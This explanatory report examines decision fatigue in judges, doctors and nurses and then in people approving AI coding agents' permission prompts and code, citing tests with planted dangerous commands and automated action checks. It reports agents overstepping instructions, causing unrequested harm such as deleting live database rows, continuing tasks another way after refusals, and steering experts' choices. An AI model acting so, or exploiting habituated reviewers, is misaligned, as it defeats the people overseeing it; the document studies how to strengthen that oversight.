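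Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, and the board usually reviewed those cases again about a month later. A judge who postpones a difficult case at the end of a long session may be making a sound decision.

### Objections about the order of cases

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases wasn't random. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, so each session could end with unrepresented prisoners and the next could begin with represented ones. The approval rate would then fall during a session and recover after the break even if the judges never tired.

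Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted after they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they didn't report how much smaller the decline became.

Glöckner also shows how the pattern could arise even if cases came in random order. He simulated a judge who rules correctly on every case, grants 36% of requests and has an hour per session. In the simulation, favourable rulings take longer, as they did in the real data. Before each case, the judge estimates whether it will fit into the remaining time. If it seems too long, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.

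With five minutes left in a session, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so favourable cases make up only about 13% of those the judge could still hear. The judge puts off longer cases, which are more often favourable, and this raises the approval rate at the start of the next session. In the simulation, approvals fell from about 45% to nearly zero within a session.

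This requires the judge to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges didn't know a case's details in advance, but Glöckner replies that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer could have been a sufficient clue. When he simulated a judge without such clues, the decline disappeared. A decline of about 15 percentage points returned when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original graph had done, and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before.

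Glöckner concedes that planning can't explain everything. He estimates that it accounts for a drop of 15 to 45 points, and it doesn't easily explain why approvals were so high first thing in the morning. He argues that the true effect of deciding many cases is probably much smaller than the graph suggests. The original drop was nearly two standard deviations, which is enormous for a psychological effect. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the mental depletion that supposedly caused it, they found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

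### Newer data from the same boards

Two of the original researchers have since collected more rulings. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, across 804 rulings. After adjustment for the facts of the case, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. A prisoner heard tenth would have a chance about 12 points lower than a similar prisoner heard first. That is still a large difference, but far smaller than the original graph implied.

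Meier and colleagues confirm that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer. Prisoners in the first three cases were about 17 percentage points more likely to have one than the rest, and those with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that lawyers explain only about three points of the difference in approvals. Glöckner's account implies that long cases should cluster at the start of a session, but Meier and colleagues found no such clustering. The decline in approvals shrank but didn't disappear when they removed the first three or last three cases of each session.

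So position probably does affect these boards' rulings, although no fully independent team has confirmed it there yet. That doesn't show that the later rulings were worse. Meier and colleagues found that each later position in a session raised the prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. They attribute this to the extra time in prison, which would make the late refusals harmful mistakes. But the same pattern would appear if the prisoners heard later were riskier in ways the files didn't record, and in that case the judges would have been right to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues think this unlikely, since 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked were balanced across positions.

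### Medical decisions by the hour

Medical researchers have found many similar trends. In 2014, Linder and colleagues reported that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, perhaps because writing a prescription is easier than explaining to a patient why an antibiotic won't help. Others found more opioid prescriptions and fewer cancer screenings later in the day. At a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

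The antibiotic result didn't recur in a much larger set of records. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two million visits to Israeli military clinics. The table shows how often doctors made each decision during the hour starting at each listed time.

| Decision | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
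| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for a respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| X-ray for lower back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the trends in the first three rows to decision fatigue. Exemptions and emergency referrals partly return to their morning levels after lunch, which is what we would expect if a break helped. But the database didn't record how ill the patients were. A soldier who wakes up too sick for duty will probably go to the clinic first thing, so doctors could grant more sick leave in the morning even if they were no less tired then.

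Researchers have also used fatigue to explain opposite trends. Linder's doctors gave patients more of something late in the day and the military doctors gave less, but researchers explained both as tired people choosing the easier option. Once you know which choice became more common, it's easy to find a reason why it was the easier one. Counting the studies for and against an effect doesn't help much if they share this weakness. For example, *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?*, a scoping review of surgeons, found six studies in favour of an effect, two against and one mixed.

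### Nurses at the end and start of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided much of this by fixing their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data. They studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently a caller needs to see someone. The full data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only the small part that allowed a fair comparison.

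The first comparison was between nurses whose shifts overlapped in the afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in practically random order, so neither got sicker callers. The second comparison was between runs of at least five calls immediately before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

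Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, which are the safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions. They also predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint. The table shows the estimates with 95% intervals. A positive difference in urgency, or an odds ratio above 1, would support decision fatigue.

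| Comparison | Difference in urgency (standard deviations) | Odds ratio for giving the usual rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break against after | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

The study was designed to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or an odds ratio of 1.5, about half the effect at the orthopaedic clinic. The intervals exclude effects that large. In the shift comparison, their upper limits are a rise of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale and an increase in usual ratings from, for example, 50% to 55%. A small effect is still possible, and the urgency result for the end of the shift is slightly in that direction.

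In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different people call at different hours, for instance once the local clinic has closed. A study that used the time of day as a measure of tiredness could therefore have wrongly concluded that tired nurses become more cautious.

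An earlier Scottish study of a similar helpline, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), did find an effect. In about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses, the nurses became more cautious the longer they went without a break. The Swedish study is stronger evidence because it followed a plan set in advance and compared nurses taking calls at the same time. But the Swedish nurses used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept tired nurses from taking shortcuts.

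Andersson and colleagues also had no record of which ratings were correct. A tired nurse who rated one serious case too low and one mild case too high would leave the average unchanged. A study of financial analysts comes closer to measuring quality, because researchers can check forecasts against a company's actual earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reports that, across 605,835 forecasts, analysts were less accurate when they issued many in one day. However, analysts may issue many forecasts on busy news days, when they have less time for each one whether or not they are tired.

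### The easy choice in a laboratory

Even if tired people choose the easy option, the parole study can't show whether a tired reviewer would approve more proposals or fewer. Refusing parole is quicker for a judge and changes nothing, whereas in a laboratory refusing a proposal changes nothing but approving it is usually quicker. A tired reviewer who prefers the status quo would refuse more sound experiments, while one who wants to save effort would approve more faulty ones.

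The second seems more likely where approval takes one click and refusal needs an explanation. The laboratory could reduce the harm by adding a button that holds a proposal until the next morning, much as the judges postponed cases. Tiredness would then cause delays as well as missed faults, and delays are easier to see. The laboratory would have to track how many proposals are held overnight, or the reviewer would start each day with yesterday's hardest cases on top of a full queue.

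A laboratory can also test for decision fatigue more cleanly than a court can. Its software can shuffle the proposals so that difficult ones don't collect at the end of the day. It can schedule breaks after a fixed number of proposals, so that reviewers don't make the choice of when to stop that Glöckner's objection depends on. If the software seeds faults at random positions, a falling detection rate would mean that the reviewer was getting worse, whether their approval rate rose or fell.

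### Rest breaks and daily caps

If the Swedish results carry over, a few hours of deciding should make a reviewer only slightly worse at catching faults. A reviewer who catches half of all faults when fresh would catch about 46% if tiredness made every fault look a tenth of a standard deviation less suspicious, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the shift comparison. Breaks are still worth having, since a 15-minute break takes only as long as three five-minute reviews, and rest restored attention in the monitoring experiments. But breaks won't fix a review process in which reviewers miss most faults even when fresh.

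The field studies offer little evidence about very high volumes. The parole judges never heard more than 35 cases in a day, the Swedish nurses had taken about 26 calls by the end of their shift, and the military doctors averaged 29 visits a day. Someone approving 384 wells is far above that range, and Ancker's yearly workload figures don't supply the missing evidence.

A daily cap is still sensible, but the laboratory should base it on how long a proper review takes. If each proposal needs five minutes and the reviewer has six hours, the cap is 72, however alert the reviewer feels. A cap of 200, chosen because reviewers report feeling fine at that point, would leave less than two minutes per proposal.

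Small effects of tiredness also weaken both the argument that campaign review keeps reviewers fresher by giving them fewer decisions and the objection that a six-hour review will be poor because it is long. However, the nurses had short pauses between calls and a new caller each time, and someone who spends six hours on a single plan has neither. A laboratory that adopts long reviews could split them over two or three days, a short delay for a campaign that will run for weeks.

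## People approving the actions and code of AI agents

The judges and nurses in those studies decided a few dozen cases a day, but an AI coding agent can ask for many more decisions. Anthropic says the permission prompts in its own agent, Claude Code, can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Developers also review the code that agents write, which involves more reading for each decision. In both jobs a person approves a machine's proposals at high volume, though neither job is the same as approving experiments.

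### One dangerous command per session

For the test that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt switched to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which uses a separate AI model to decide whether each action may go ahead.

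The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

Putting a person behind the automated check would have added little. The testers and the check both stopped 137 commands, the check alone stopped another 800, the testers alone stopped six, and neither stopped 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check by itself. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. They caught six, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

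### Missing most faults from the start

The steep drop from 17% to 5% accounts for few of the misses, because testers early in a session already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had kept up the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and missed about 874 instead of 910. The decline therefore explains about 4% of the misses, and shorter sessions would prevent few of them. Turan's fatigue curve begins with a perfect reviewer, so it leaves out nearly all of this failure.

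The testers may have been habituated before they started, though. Anyone who already used coding agents could have clicked through thousands of similar prompts before the study, and that habituation wouldn't wear off between sessions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about them over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

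The testers also had a coding task to finish, and nobody had told them to look for danger. Similarly, people in the flight simulations missed a steady machine's failures mainly when they had other jobs to do.

It's also unclear how much of the decline the earlier prompts caused. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the command's position. If it did, the earlier prompts probably caused the decline. If the position depended on how long each session lasted, the testers who had seen 50 prompts might have been the fastest clickers, and they might have done just as badly on their fifth prompt.

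Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group. If it had 100 testers, a detection rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%, which is still below the early rate. Planting several faults at random positions in each reviewer's sequence of proposals would settle what caused the difference.

### How much the artificial setting matters

The testers were working on somebody else's project, and nothing they approved could hurt them, so people guarding their own files might check more carefully. Anthropic calls the testers developers in its chart of the results, so they presumably knew what a destructive command looks like, but they had no history with the project to help them spot an odd request. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, if anything.

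The dangerous command was also rare, appearing only once per session. People did much better in two other tests where faults were common. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people with no software background approved or refused every action an assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. In the other test, a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure.

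| Test | Did people know to look for bad actions? | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid coding study | No | One per session | 13.6% |
| Simulated day | They knew they were supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% |
| Browser game | Yes | About 34% | About 66% |

Players of the game missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, which are probably the closest match to those in Anthropic's test. The three tests used different people and different faults, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity and how much to the warning. The game was also informal, and anyone could play it as often as they liked.

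A rough calculation suggests that the rarity of bad actions could greatly lower the share that people catch. Yan's participants wrongly refused about 6% of the actions that the task needed. On the bell-curve model from the experiments on rare faults, that implies that the average bad action looked about 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious than the average good one. If the same people met one bad action in 50 and considered a missed bad action and a needless refusal equally bad, their best threshold for refusing would catch only about 11% of the bad actions. That this is close to 13.6% is partly luck. A clearly dangerous command should look far more suspicious than a lounge pass, and missing one should matter far more than a needless refusal. Still, people who aren't tired can miss most faults if they act as if faults are very rare.

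Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions where people approved the actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among those under the automated check, the figure was 2.4%. Most users had chosen their own mode, and may have done so to suit the work, so the quality of review may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is some reason to think that poor detection isn't limited to paid testers.

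A fair comparison with the check also needs the number of harmless commands each side refused, because a check that refused everything would stop every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report that number for the test. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. That version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

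Some of those 52 actions were discovered because an employee had refused them, so some people do read their prompts. Anthropic says that the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, but the testers' reviews were mostly not careful.

### Approval rates and disabled prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though the rate alone can't prove that.

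OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share of requests than people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent takes 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where it needs no permission. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720, or 99%. Software doesn't get bored, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is bored.

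People also often avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people stopped 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, per-action approval would stop only about 10% overall, because a quarter of sessions would have no prompts. Standing permissions would lower that further. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking.

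A laboratory that requires a signature for each experiment could run into the same problem. If the software lets scientists approve a whole plate at once, busy scientists will do so. Each signature will then cover many experiments, though nobody will have planned the longer review that a larger approval should get.

Switching off approval prompts isn't always careless. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention inside a sandbox, where a mistake could do little damage. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them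 have probably stopped approving steps in advance and now watch the work and step in instead. A scientist who lets a round run while watching the readings is supervising in much the same way, but a log of approvals wouldn't record it.

People's accounts of how carefully they review are a poor guide to what they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who said they reviewed an agent's code carefully were only slightly more careful, if at all, when approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance.

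Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users probably hear of more problems and also approve more, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

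Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals may instead learn the effects of fatigue or a deadline. That would be a serious mistake in a laboratory. If a hurried reviewer approves forty solvent changes without reading them, the software could learn that solvent changes need no sign-off and let later ones through without review.

### Prompts that leave out the fault

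Paying attention doesn't help if the prompt doesn't contain the information the reviewer needs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm was confirmed in 158, and the others described flaws or ways to exploit them. The way users handled approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31, the prompts gave them too little information to judge (a few reports involved both).

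Some of these prompts were too short to show what the user was approving. Approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever is in that file, though the request looks routine. Other prompts were too complicated, such as one that appeared after a user asked an agent to replace a word in a file. The agent asked permission to run a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and the prompt offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. Neither prompt stated what would happen to the files, which was what the user cared about.

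People seldom post about the prompts that worked, so 31 out of 290 doesn't measure how often prompts are uninformative. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives better evidence that the text of a command isn't always enough to judge whether it's safe. It pairs dangerous tasks with harmless versions that have the same request and command but run in a workspace where the command does no damage. One example is a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. Automated approvers that read only the text blocked both the dangerous tasks and the harmless versions. Those that could observe the command's effects let through less harm and also blocked fewer of the harmless versions. The approvers were software, so boredom can't explain this result.

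Laboratory instructions have the same weakness. Whether "Transfer 50 µL from A3 to B3" is safe depends on what is in the two wells, which can change when someone reloads the rack. If the approval prompt listed the resulting mixture, the reviewer could catch faults that the instruction alone doesn't reveal.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell what an agent does after they refuse a request. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped requesting approval and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. Users often want an agent to find a safer way to finish, but a chemist who refuses a reagent because it is toxic would want to know if the agent has replaced it with a closely related one.

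### People who review agents' code repeatedly

A session of permission prompts lasts hours at most, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviewing over months. It uses records of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that someone examines before adding them to a project. The records cover about seven months of 2025 and come from popular public projects on the website GitHub. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

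| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews only commented, without approving the code or formally asking for changes. A pull request can receive several reviews before anyone approves it, so 42.4% is a share of reviews, not the share of agents' code that was accepted.

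Yu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, and by that measure approval rose only from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is consistent with the larger rise, which compares only the first and last tenths. Averaging the approval rates for the first five tenths and the last five gives 29.3% and 36.7%, almost the same as the figures for the halves. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

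Meanwhile, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time the code sat in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully. A reviewer could wait until the next morning and then spend ten seconds on the code. Yu and colleagues think the increase is more likely due to backlogs or lower priority for agents' code.

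### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation for several reasons. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, so software updates that improved everyone's agents at once don't seem to fully explain the trend. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and reviewers didn't become more lenient towards code written by people in the same projects. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's, but by June the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher than for people's.

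The last comparison rules out general leniency, but it doesn't favour habituation over justified trust, because both would apply only to agents' code. The finding about experience is also less decisive than it seems, because reviewers who have worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them. The code they see would then improve with their own experience, regardless of the date.

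The argument from comments is the most important because comments are the closest thing to a measure of effort in the records. Yu and colleagues reason that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, which they take as a sign of less inspection. But the number of comments also depends on how many problems the code has, so an equally careful reviewer would leave fewer comments on better code.

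The drop in comments may even be just a result of the rise in approvals. Suppose that reviewers leave no line comments when they approve. The table's figures would then work out to 1.40 comments per non-approving review in the first tenth and 1.37 in the last, which is almost no change. Reviewers do sometimes comment on code they approve, so this is an extreme case. But it means that the 22% fall in comments adds little to what the approval rates already showed.

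Reviewers can be right to trust an agent and still miss many of its faults. Suppose 10% of an agent's pull requests are faulty and reviewers stop 60% of those. Faults then get through in 4% of all pull requests. If the agent improves until only 5% are faulty, and reviewers relax until they stop only 30% of those, faults get through in 3.5%. The project is slightly better off and the reviewers have good reason to trust the agent more, but their review is half as effective. A laboratory in that position should stop relying on its reviewers to catch faults, even though its software has improved.

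Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they can't tell from their records how many faults got through. A team can learn more by tracking what happens after approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that tries to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or reverts (changes that someone has to undo). These counts miss faults that nobody has noticed, but they are still much closer to what a laboratory needs than an approval rate.

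### From coding agents to experiments

Anthropic's test counted misses, but only in one artificial session per person, while the pull-request records cover months of real projects without showing how many faults reviewers missed. Together, they suggest that people may be poor at catching an agent's faults from the beginning, and that experience makes them object less without necessarily making them better at catching faults. To show that detection actually falls, a study would have to plant faults in agents' code for experienced reviewers to find over several months, and nobody has done this.

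Neither design involved scientists or experiments, and the differences could push the results either way. The testers saw a clearly dangerous command, while many laboratory faults are subtler, such as a concentration range that misses the interesting region. On the other hand, scientists have a stake in their own experiments that the testers lacked. They should also have more reason to look before approving, because a laboratory can't get back the tissue it has used, whereas developers can undo many mistakes by restoring old versions of the code. The 13.6% is therefore best taken as a warning about prompts that interrupt other work, not as an estimate for a chemist who has set aside an afternoon for reviewing.

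The closest evidence on scientific judgment is Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The trial examined choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. With two options and no influence from the agent, the figure would be about 50%.

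The analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes, because the options were reasonable. But experimental design involves many similar choices, such as which control to run and which region of conditions to explore next. A scientist could read every proposal carefully, find nothing wrong, and still end up running a campaign that the software's suggestions had steered.

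## Trials of ways to keep frequent sign-off attentive

The testers in Anthropic's study were busy with other work, so their failure doesn't prove that asking a person about every action can't work. People respond well to some signals even in busy workplaces. Nurses in Philadelphia answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and staff in the Boston intensive care units obeyed nearly all the alerts about older patients. Per-experiment approval also lets a reviewer refuse one bad well without delaying the rest of the plate. If poor design causes most of the misses, a laboratory should try to fix the design before giving up per-experiment approval.

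Mitchell and colleagues want developers of AI agents to give the needs of overseers the same priority as the agents' abilities. Their proposals include deliberate friction at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, staff rotation, and work that keeps people's skills fresh. They did not test these measures. Most trials of similar ideas come from hospitals and computer security.

A remedy that works today may also fail as a laboratory grows. A reviewer who reads 72 proposals in a six-hour day can spend five minutes on each. If the software starts sending 720 a day, each gets 30 seconds unless the remedy reduces the number that need reading.

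### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital displayed its alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other.

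Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other, but the tiered hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't measure attention. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Compliance with those was 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but Paterno and colleagues did not randomise, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

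A hospital in Baltimore removed its intermediate-severity alerts for drug interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert, so that they knew which alert the doctor was answering. Among those orders, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

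That rise may not reflect any extra attention. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the average from 2.1% to 3.9% without anyone reading more carefully. The number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175, so the hospital may have lost some useful warnings. The hospital had also hoped that doctors would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

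The Boston hospital that changed its prescribing software in 2015 provides a cleaner comparison, because it tracked each severity tier separately. In 2016 it halved the number of interaction alerts by no longer showing the least severe ones. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle tier. Showing fewer alerts probably helped, but doctors still overrode about seven in eight of the most severe ones.

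Ranking is one of the few remedies that could work for 720 proposals, because a program could pick the 72 most suspicious and leave the reviewer five minutes for each. The reviewer could then catch only the faults in those 72, as with the screening programs modelled earlier.

### Changing what sets off an alarm

In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward, where they also had other tasks, such as calling the pharmacy. Half used the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half used settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11. Participants addressed 68.9% of the alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the adjusted ones. They handled 9.5% incorrectly under the default settings and 2.6% under the adjusted ones.

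Eight alarms in each version needed action, and the seven removed alarms did not. With the default settings, a participant who answered all eight important alarms and a little under half of the others would have a response rate of about 69%. With the adjusted settings, one who answered all eight and half of the remaining three would have a rate of about 86%. The response rates are therefore consistent with participants answering every important alarm under both settings. The adjusted settings did have the benefit of lowering perceived workload, from 57.6 to 52.4 on a standard index.

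On real wards, cutting alarms has proved easier than changing how people respond to them. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues changed the default alarm settings in an intensive care unit and retrained its nurses (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, 2016). Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, but the nurses' attitudes towards alarms barely changed. An Israeli hospital trained nurses to set alarm limits themselves instead of leaving this to physicians (*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Most of the nurses became more confident about doing so, but the share of alarms that drew any visible response rose only from 65% to 69% in the children's unit, which could easily be chance, and stayed at 50% in the adult unit.

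Boston Medical Center decided that every audible alarm on a cardiology ward must call for immediate action, according to ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*. It turned some low-level warnings into silent on-screen messages and upgraded others to crisis alarms. When a crisis alarm turned out to be pointless, the nurse had to fix the cause, for example by adjusting that patient's alarm limits with a second nurse's agreement. The hospital also widened some default limits and had staff replace patients' electrodes daily.

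Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to under 10,000. The hospital bought no new equipment and saw no harm to patients, although six weeks on one ward is too little to rule out a rare disaster. The hospital's director of clinical engineering says in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff responded more once every alarm was actionable. This observation had no control group, but it is more encouraging than the results from the other wards.

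A laboratory could copy the rule about pointless alarms. Whenever a sign-off request was unnecessary, the reviewer would propose a change to the rule that triggered it, and a colleague would have to agree, because a tired reviewer might switch off a useful check. With 720 proposals a day, this should work much better than asking people to concentrate, since a single change can remove the same pointless request from hundreds of later proposals. It would help less if the software kept proposing new kinds of experiment.

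Some evidence also suggests that people keep responding quickly to the most serious signals as volume grows. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The high-severity response slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while the low-severity response slowed by as much for about every five. The busier departments had an alarm about every 30 seconds. If the trend stayed linear, ten times that rate would add about eight seconds to the high-severity response and nearly four minutes to the low-severity one. No department came near that volume, so the trend may well not hold. Monitors also label alarms by severity, whereas the worst proposals in a laboratory may carry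 no label.

### Blocking the dangerous choice

A system can block an action instead of only warning about it. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a version of this at two Philadelphia hospitals. Their alert concerned the anticoagulant warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause bleeding when taken together. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The control group got the hospitals' usual intervention by a pharmacist.

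Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part in the trial, and their orders set off 342 alerts. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases with the near-hard stop, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the new alert seemed so obviously better that it would be unethical to use the old method on anyone. Six months into the trial, the same board stopped it because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, though none came to harm. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days.

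The near-hard stop fired 194 times. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of those orders, but they dropped 111, about 85 more. That is about 21 extra dropped orders for each delayed treatment. Whether they justify the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial didn't measure.

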